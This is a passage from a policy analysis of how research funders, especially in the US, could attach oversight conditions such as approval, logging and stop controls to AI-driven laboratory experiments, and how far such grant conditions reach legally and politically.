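Even with two factual questions, researchers will disagree about borderline cases. For example, a scientist who glances at the software's suggestion and clicks "accept" has arguably decided on each experiment. The funder could publish examples and answer questions within ten days. Its answers would be binding as long as the applicant described the facts correctly. Deciding what counts as hazardous would still require some judgment.

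Finding reviewers is harder. Bloomfield and colleagues note that members of research ethics committees already judge studies far outside their expertise. Many of the draft's questions, such as who can stop the robot and what happens if a sensor fails, need little knowledge of AI. Judging whether a design tool could produce a dangerous virus does need a specialist, so high-tier projects go to a central panel. Smaller institutions could share reviewers through regional committees, as Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest.

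Given the record of data plans and ethics training, critics have good reason to expect paperwork without effect. The draft differs because it requires working stop controls and links the log to payment, but nobody has tested the combination. Counting accidents would be a poor test because serious ones are rare. If one project in 100 had a serious accident each year and the condition halved that rate, a trial would need roughly 4,700 projects in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Auditors could learn more by secretly adding to a run a harmless sequence that breaks the limits and seeing whether anyone stops it. A funder could introduce the condition in stages, choose at random which projects go first, and compare the results of such tests between projects with and without the condition.

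Review could also delay useful science. NIH committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to decide, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary and are hard to appeal. The draft would give reviewers ten working days for a standard project and 30 for a high-tier one. If reviewers missed the deadline for a standard project, the team could start within the limits it had proposed. High-tier projects would have to wait, but applicants could appeal to someone outside the funding programme.

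Epidemics are the hardest case. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) suggests that the proposed data levels might have restricted early studies of how mutations helped the virus enter cells or escape antibodies. Bloomfield and colleagues propose lifting the restrictions for any pathogen that causes a significant outbreak. That would help only if officials acted within days, so a funder should decide in advance who can grant the exemption. Teams would still keep their logs and stop controls, since neither requires waiting for a reviewer.

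A grant may last five years, and the project's AI tools will change many times in that period. In 2024 PCAST considered generative AI far too unreliable to run continuously without human oversight, and models have improved greatly since. The main terms of the draft therefore don't name specific models. Examples and technical thresholds would go in an annex. The funder would update the annex each year and apply the changes from the next payment. The team would also repeat its stop tests whenever it changed the model.

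### Access to the Genesis Mission

A government could attach conditions to the computers, data and laboratories that researchers use, instead of to money. The United States is building a large platform where it could do this. The White House launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 through Executive Order 14363, according to *AI Scientific Discovery Order Implications For Life Sciences* (Levine, Scott and Brennan, 2026). The Department of Energy leads the programme, which combines supercomputers, AI models, scientific data and instruments. The department's *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team* describes both software for "multi-agent workflows", in which several AI agents work on a task, and plans to connect the computers with experimental facilities.

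The table shows the terms in the Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026) that are closest to the draft condition. An "other transaction" is not legally a grant, but participants still accept conditions in return for money, and some also get access to the national laboratories.

| Subject | Sample Genesis terms |
|---|---|
| Payment | In the milestone version, the department pays only after it accepts the work |
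| Stopping work | A national laboratory may halt a participant's activities there for breaking its safety or security rules |
| Incidents | Participants report hospitalisations, failures of hazard controls and other serious events "as soon as possible" |
| Records | Participants keep research records for three years after the final report and open them to auditors |
| Partners | Required terms on matters such as security and confidentiality also bind subcontractors |
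| Security review | The department may exclude a person or restrict data access, and nobody can appeal its decision on the review |

Most of the security terms concern foreign influence. For example, foreign organisations need a waiver to take part, and participants must send the department an updated list of project staff every year. The sample data agreement defines "High-Risk AI" as systems whose misuse or failure could materially affect matters such as safety, biosafety or national security. The template for building a model also has optional wording on control and reducing the risk of misuse. However, the funding agreement does not require participants to explain how software will choose experiments or who must approve them. The department could add the draft's approval and logging terms without much redesign, since it already controls payments and can stop work at its sites.

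User rules for the platform were still in development this year. In March an expert group was working on a plan for cybersecurity and user vetting (Department of Energy, *DOE Genesis Mission Launched*, 2026). The department can change terms quickly. It posted its first sample agreements on 31 March (Department of Energy, *Sample OT and Project Agreements for DE FOA 0003612*, 2026) and a new version on 2 July.

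Access conditions have a practical advantage over grant conditions because a platform's operator can see some of what users do and cut them off within minutes. They can also bind a company that has no grant but wants the data. Mondaq's *Genesis Mission*, a legal commentary, expects the agreements to become so standard that compliance will be "the price of admission". However, the operator cannot see work done off the platform. The enzyme team could avoid the Genesis platform entirely by renting commercial computers and using its own robot.

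Strict access rules can also deter researchers. Michelman (2026) reports in *New NIH security rules for genomic data sets are slowing research* that new NIH security requirements for genetic data have slowed projects and led scientists to look for workarounds. One neuroscientist who wanted data on adolescent brain development first had to deal with a federal standard for protecting highly sensitive information.

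The two approaches would work best together. GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* quotes a speaker at a Genesis summit who predicted that "any federally funded researcher will have AI in the loop". If that happens on public platforms, those platforms could record the software's choices automatically, and funders could accept the records as part of the log. Laboratories would still have to record what their robots did and who approved it.

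## How far public grants reach, and how long their conditions last

A grant condition on AI-driven experiments would apply only where public money goes, and businesses now pay for most research. It would also last only as long as the government of the day wanted to keep it.

### Who pays for research

Businesses paid for 75 per cent of US research and development (R&D) in 2024, according to NCSES, NSF's statistics centre. The federal government paid for about 19 per cent, based on figures in NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*.

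Statisticians count research spending either by who does the research or by who pays for it. Only the count by who pays measures a funder's influence, because the other count records a company's work on a government contract as business spending. The newest European and Chinese figures count by who does the research.

| Share of R&D spending | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
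| Done by businesses | 77% (2024) | 66.5% (2024) | 77.4% (2025) |
| Done by universities | About 12% (2024) | 21.4% (2024) | 8.7% (2025) |
| Paid for by businesses | 75% (2024) | 55% (2015) | 79% (reported in 2025) |
| Paid for by government | 19%, federal only (2024) | 31% (2015) | At most 21% (reported in 2025) |

The EU figures for 2024 come from Eurostat's *EU spending on R&D exceeded €403 billion in 2024* (2025). The 2015 figures, from the European Parliamentary Research Service (2018), are old and include Britain, but the government share has probably not changed much. Eurostat reports that EU governments budgeted about €127 billion for R&D in 2024, roughly 32 per cent of that year's total. The Chinese figures for 2025 come from the official statistical bulletin, 国家统计局's *2025年全国科技经费投入统计公报* (2026), and the 79 per cent figure comes from Caixin's *3.6 Trillion Yuan a Year* (2025).

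Governments have more influence over basic research, which seeks knowledge without a particular use in mind. The US federal government paid for 40 per cent of it in 2024, down from 58 per cent in 2000, while the business share rose from 19 to 34 per cent. Universities depend even more on public money. They spent $117.7 billion on R&D in the 2024 fiscal year and covered about a quarter of it themselves, according to Andrews in *University Investments in Research Continue to Grow, According to New Data*. The federal government paid for roughly half.

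A single funder controls much less than these national shares suggest. Horizon Europe's budget of about €95 billion over seven years works out each year to roughly 3 per cent of the EU's R&D spending. In 2025 NSFC awarded 37 billion yuan, about 13 per cent of China's spending on basic research but less than 1 per cent of its total R&D spending.

The public share is also shrinking in rich countries. The OECD (2026) reports that businesses' share of R&D across its mostly wealthy member countries rose from 67 per cent in 2010 to 73 per cent. In the United States, the federal share of basic and applied research combined peaked at 63 per cent in the mid-1960s and had fallen to 34 per cent by 2022 (NCSES's *Business Sector Funded Half of U.S. Research Performance in 2022*). NIH probably had more influence over biology when it wrote its 1976 guidelines than any funder has over AI-driven research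 today.

### Why the averages flatter the funder

Much federal research money is not awarded as grants. In 2024 about 43 per cent went to the government's own laboratories and research centres, and 19 per cent went to businesses, mostly from the Defense Department. Universities received about 31 per cent, so a condition on university grants alone would directly cover less than 6 per cent of all US R&D. Agencies can also write similar conditions into contracts and impose them on their own laboratories.

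AI-driven research also depends on models and computing power that companies own. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 agents running on its Claude model had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted for gene editing. In October CNN reported that nobody yet knew what the system did. When a company pays for such a search without a grant, no funder can require a risk assessment beforehand or inspect the log afterwards.

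R&D spending is a poor guide to risk. Two-thirds of American R&D money goes to developing products and processes, much of it to software. A 21-hour database search would add almost nothing to those totals, even if it found something dangerous.

The averages are less misleading for laboratory work on dangerous microbes. About three-quarters of US research on human pathogens has federal funding, according to an estimate cited in the debate over DNA screening. A grant condition would therefore cover much of the work of making and testing hazardous designs, but a smaller share of the work of generating them with software.

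### How a condition spreads

A condition can affect projects that the funder does not pay for. Suppose a country has 100 AI-driven projects. Federal grants pay for 30 at universities, another 20 are at the same universities but have other funding, and 50 are at companies without grants. A condition that applies only to funded projects covers 30. If it applies to the whole institution, as NIH's rules on recombinant DNA have since 1978, it covers all 50 at the universities. A rule about where grantees buy their DNA may also affect some of the companies, if suppliers decide to screen every customer.

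Journals can extend a standard further, because company scientists want to publish too. In 2005 leading medical journals began refusing to publish clinical trials that had not been publicly registered from the start, whoever had paid for them. Registrations on ClinicalTrials.gov rose by 73 per cent between May and October that year. Journals could similarly require a log with any paper on an AI-driven experiment. This would not affect companies that keep their results secret. The poor record of journals' AI disclosure rules also suggests that editors would have to check for the log themselves.

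Companies sometimes adopt a funder's standard voluntarily, as several biotechnology firms did with the NIH guidelines, but voluntary commitments are easy to reverse. Many American universities once promised the government they would apply the federal rules on human research to all their studies, including privately funded ones. A large number later withdrew the promise to gain flexibility, though they generally kept some form of review.

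### When the work moves to other money

A strict condition may lead scientists to look for another funder. The best evidence comes from research on human embryonic stem cells, where President George W. Bush limited federal funding in August 2001 to cell lines that already existed. In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) used publications and citations to compare the field with similar research, and estimated that American output fell 35 to 40 per cent below the expected level, mostly between 2001 and 2003. Output then recovered, largely because of elite universities and Americans who worked with foreign partners. In 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion in state borrowing for stem cell research.

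The restriction therefore reduced the research at first and later changed who did it. Scientists at rich universities could find other money, but those elsewhere often could not. This pattern is worrying for a safety rule because the funder may no longer be able to see the work that continues.

But the stem cell policy was close to a ban, and a lighter condition gives people less reason to leave. The draft condition for AI-driven experiments would take an estimated 2 to 5 per cent of a team's working time. Few scientists would give up a federal grant to avoid that, but a company that could pay for the work itself might turn down a small one.

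A university can also fall outside a grant condition because of how it pays for an experiment. In 2022 scientists at Boston University combined the spike protein of the Omicron variant with an early strain of the COVID-19 virus. NIH officials asked why nobody had told them in advance. The university answered that it had paid for the experiments itself and that NIH money had only helped to develop the tools. The university's biosafety committee and the city's health commission had approved the work, and there is no evidence that the university chose the funding to avoid a federal review.

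Nobody appears to have measured whether grant conditions on AI lead researchers to switch to private or foreign funders. Scientists who want to move have more places to go than they did in 2001. NCSES estimates that China's R&D spending, adjusted for prices, overtook America's in 2024. China's ethics rules apply regardless of who funds the research, so a scientist who moved there would still face some regulation.

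### Constitutional limits on US conditions

Recipients must be able to tell what they are agreeing to. In 1981 the Supreme Court held that any conditions Congress attaches to money for the states must be unambiguous. In 1987 the Court added that a condition should relate to the purpose of the spending. It let Congress withhold some highway money from states with a drinking age below 21, because young drunk drivers make roads less safe. Both cases concerned states, but judges have also applied the idea of clear notice to other recipients.

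A duty to supervise a robot plainly relates to the purpose of a laboratory grant. Clear notice is harder to provide. A university that lost its funding over a "substantial risk" it had failed to recognise could argue that the government never explained the term. A funder that updates its technical limits every year, as the draft condition proposes, should say so in the original award.

The First Amendment, which protects free speech, also limits grant conditions. A 2003 law required organisations that fought HIV abroad with American money to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down the requirement for American organisations by six votes to two. The Court held that the government may decide what its programme pays for, but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside it.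 In 2020 the Court ruled that the organisations' foreign affiliates had no such protection.

A funder could therefore require grantees to disclose in papers from the project when software chose the experiments. It would have a much weaker case for requiring a university to endorse the government's views on AI, or for forbidding its staff to criticise them.

Limits on publishing hazardous designs are harder to impose. In 1991 a federal judge ruled for Stanford University against an NIH contract term that let officials block the release of preliminary results from artificial heart research. The judge found the term too vague and an unconstitutional restraint on speech. A trial court's ruling does not bind other courts, and a narrow rule about dangerous viruses would be easier to justify. Still, a condition that lets a funder veto publication would probably face a legal challenge.

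Institution-wide duties have better legal support. In 2006 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that denied certain federal funds to an entire university if any part of it refused military recruiters equal access. The Court reasoned that Congress could have required that access directly. Congress could also regulate dangerous laboratories directly, so it can probably make a university's grants depend on safety across the campus. An agency would still need some authority from Congress to impose such a condition itself.

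### The terminations of 2025

Federal agencies have terminated thousands of grants since January 2025, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The grants were worth billions of dollars, and agencies often argued that the work no longer matched the administration's policies (Congressional Research Service, *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants*, 2026). Many of the grants NIH terminated concerned diversity or gender identity. The agencies commonly relied on a term in the grant agreements that allows termination if an award "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities".

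In June 2025 a federal judge in Boston ruled that NIH had illegally ended hundreds of grants. In August the Supreme Court voted five to four to let NIH keep the terminations in force while the case continued. The majority thought that claims over cancelled grants probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but generally cannot order an agency to restart a project. A different majority of five left in place the part of the ruling against the NIH guidance that had led to the terminations. In September another federal judge in Boston ruled that the government had violated Harvard's free speech rights by cutting more than $2 billion in research funding, and the government appealed.

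A researcher may be right about the law and still lose the project, because a laboratory cannot keep its staff for years while courts decide who should hear the case.

Terminating a grant also creates a safety risk. Most of the grant's duties end with it, but the laboratory still has its cultures, design files and trained models, and may have no paid staff to look after them. A funder should specify in the award which duties continue after termination, such as keeping the log and destroying hazardous samples, and set aside money to carry them out.

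Agencies can drop conditions as quickly as they can drop grants. From the 2023 fiscal year, the Department of Energy's Office of Science required applicants to submit a plan for promoting inclusive and equitable research, and reviewers had to assess it. In January 2025, within days of President Trump's return to office, the office ended the requirement and stopped asking reviewers to read the plans already submitted. The condition lasted a little over two years, and ending it required neither a vote in Congress nor a public consultation. An agency could end a requirement for AI risk plans in the same way if it had the same legal basis.

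HHS has removed one source of delay in changing its grant regulations. For decades it gave the public notice and a chance to comment first. It ended that commitment in March 2025, according to Jenner & Block's *OMB Proposes Major Overhaul of Federal Grant Rules* (2026).

### The proposed grant rule of 2026

In May 2026, OMB and 41 agencies proposed a regulation that would make grants easier to end and give political appointees more control over who receives them.

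| Subject | Existing practice | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing projects | Agencies rely mainly on expert review | Senior appointees also review awards, and peer review "remains advisory" |
| Test for appointees | None across the government | Where applicable, awards must "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities" |
| Ending an award without a breach | The award no longer serves programme goals or agency priorities | The agency decides that termination is in its interest |
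| Suspending an award without a breach | No general power | The agency decides that suspension is in its interest |

The government's main reason is accountability. OMB argues in its *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026) that federal grants have grown enormously without matching oversight, and that money has therefore gone to projects that do not serve the public. Its examples include diversity programmes, "non-replicable and highly misleading studies" and laboratories doing gain-of-function research. OMB also wants to spare recipients "unnecessary add-on requirements". Outside government, leaders in the Conservative Action Project welcomed the proposal, according to ConservativeHQ's *Conservative Leaders Applaud OMB's Common Sense Proposed Reforms to Federal Grant Making*.

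Elected governments have a legitimate role in setting research priorities. A quick way to end a worrying project could also be useful, and NIH lacked one in EcoHealth's case. But agencies can already stop a project that breaches its safety terms, so they do not need this much discretion for that purpose. An official who considers an AI risk plan unnecessary could also use the argument about burdens to remove it.

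Critics doubt that political appointees can judge the science. NIH alone funds tens of thousands of grants a year, according to *White House proposes new rules giving political appointees final say* (Vergano, 2026). The article also quotes a statement by Jules Barbati-Dajches of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who warned that politically connected industries could gain "a functional veto" over research into the risks of their products. That could include research into the dangers of AI. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities objects in *Congress Should Block OMB Grantmaking Rule Permanently to Rein In Administration Abuses* (2026) that an appointee could reject an applicant to punish unrelated views and cite the President's priorities as the reason. *Major Overhaul Affecting Federal Grant Recipients*, from the law firm Potomac Law Group, compares the new power to the government's right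 to cancel a purchase for convenience, but adds that grants differ fundamentally from purchases.

Wide termination powers could also weaken safety conditions, because a team has less to gain from complying if it may lose its grant anyway. Suppose a team that breaks a condition has a 40 per cent chance of being caught by an auditor and losing $1 million in remaining funds. The breach then has an expected cost of $400,000. If there is also a one-in-four chance that the government will end the award for unrelated reasons before the audit, the expected cost falls to $300,000.

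OMB planned to put the regulation into force on 1 October 2026. The proposal drew almost half a million responses, according to Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026), and some opponents threatened to sue. Congress then blocked it in a temporary spending law, which passed the Senate 90–6 and the House 370–48, as Nonprofit Brief reported. The block also covers any substantially similar OMB rule, but it expires on 11 December. In mid-November Congress still had to decide whether to extend it, according to Federal News Network's *Congress needs to decide whether it'll continue to block the administration's planned* (2026).

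Agencies can act separately in the meantime. The American Institute of Biological Sciences, which opposes the regulation, reports in *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* that NSF has removed from its draft the provisions based only on OMB's proposal. Other agencies are still writing parts of that proposal into their policies.

### Conditions and statutes

American grant rules form a hierarchy, with the statute behind a programme at the top, then federal regulations, then agency guidance and the terms of each award. A president can order agencies to change the lower levels, but only Congress can repeal a statute. A statute can also bind a company that has never applied for a grant, which no grant condition can do directly.

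A condition can still last a long time without its own statute. NIH's guidelines on recombinant DNA have survived for fifty years under presidents of both parties. Scientists helped write them, and NIH relaxed them as the evidence improved, so few people had a strong reason to abolish them. The inclusion plans, by contrast, were politically divisive from the start. An AI safety condition is more likely to last if it deals with hazards that both parties recognise, such as a robot handling a toxin unsupervised.

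Requirements set by statute also depend on agencies to carry them out. For years the FDA and NIH rarely enforced the 2007 law on clinical trials, and there is no public sign that NSF has carried out Congress's 2022 instruction on risks to society.

Congress can also use annual spending laws. Since 1996, it has used each year's health budget to ban federal funding for research that destroys human embryos. Such a provision binds agencies, but it controls only federal money and lapses unless Congress renews it.

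The NIH public access policy combines the two approaches. Congress required the deposits, but NIH worked out the checks and penalties and could later end the 12-month delay without a new law. Similarly, in the European Union, the regulation that created Horizon Europe requires the ethics self-assessment, and the Commission writes the questions.

Congress could pass a statute setting basic duties for laboratories that run AI-driven experiments, requiring them to assess the hazards, keep a person in charge of dangerous steps, preserve the log and report accidents. The statute could cover private laboratories as well and fund an agency to inspect them. Funders could then set the technical limits and revise them as the tools change. Although hard to repeal, a statute that named particular models or fixed a threshold for today's software would soon be out of date.
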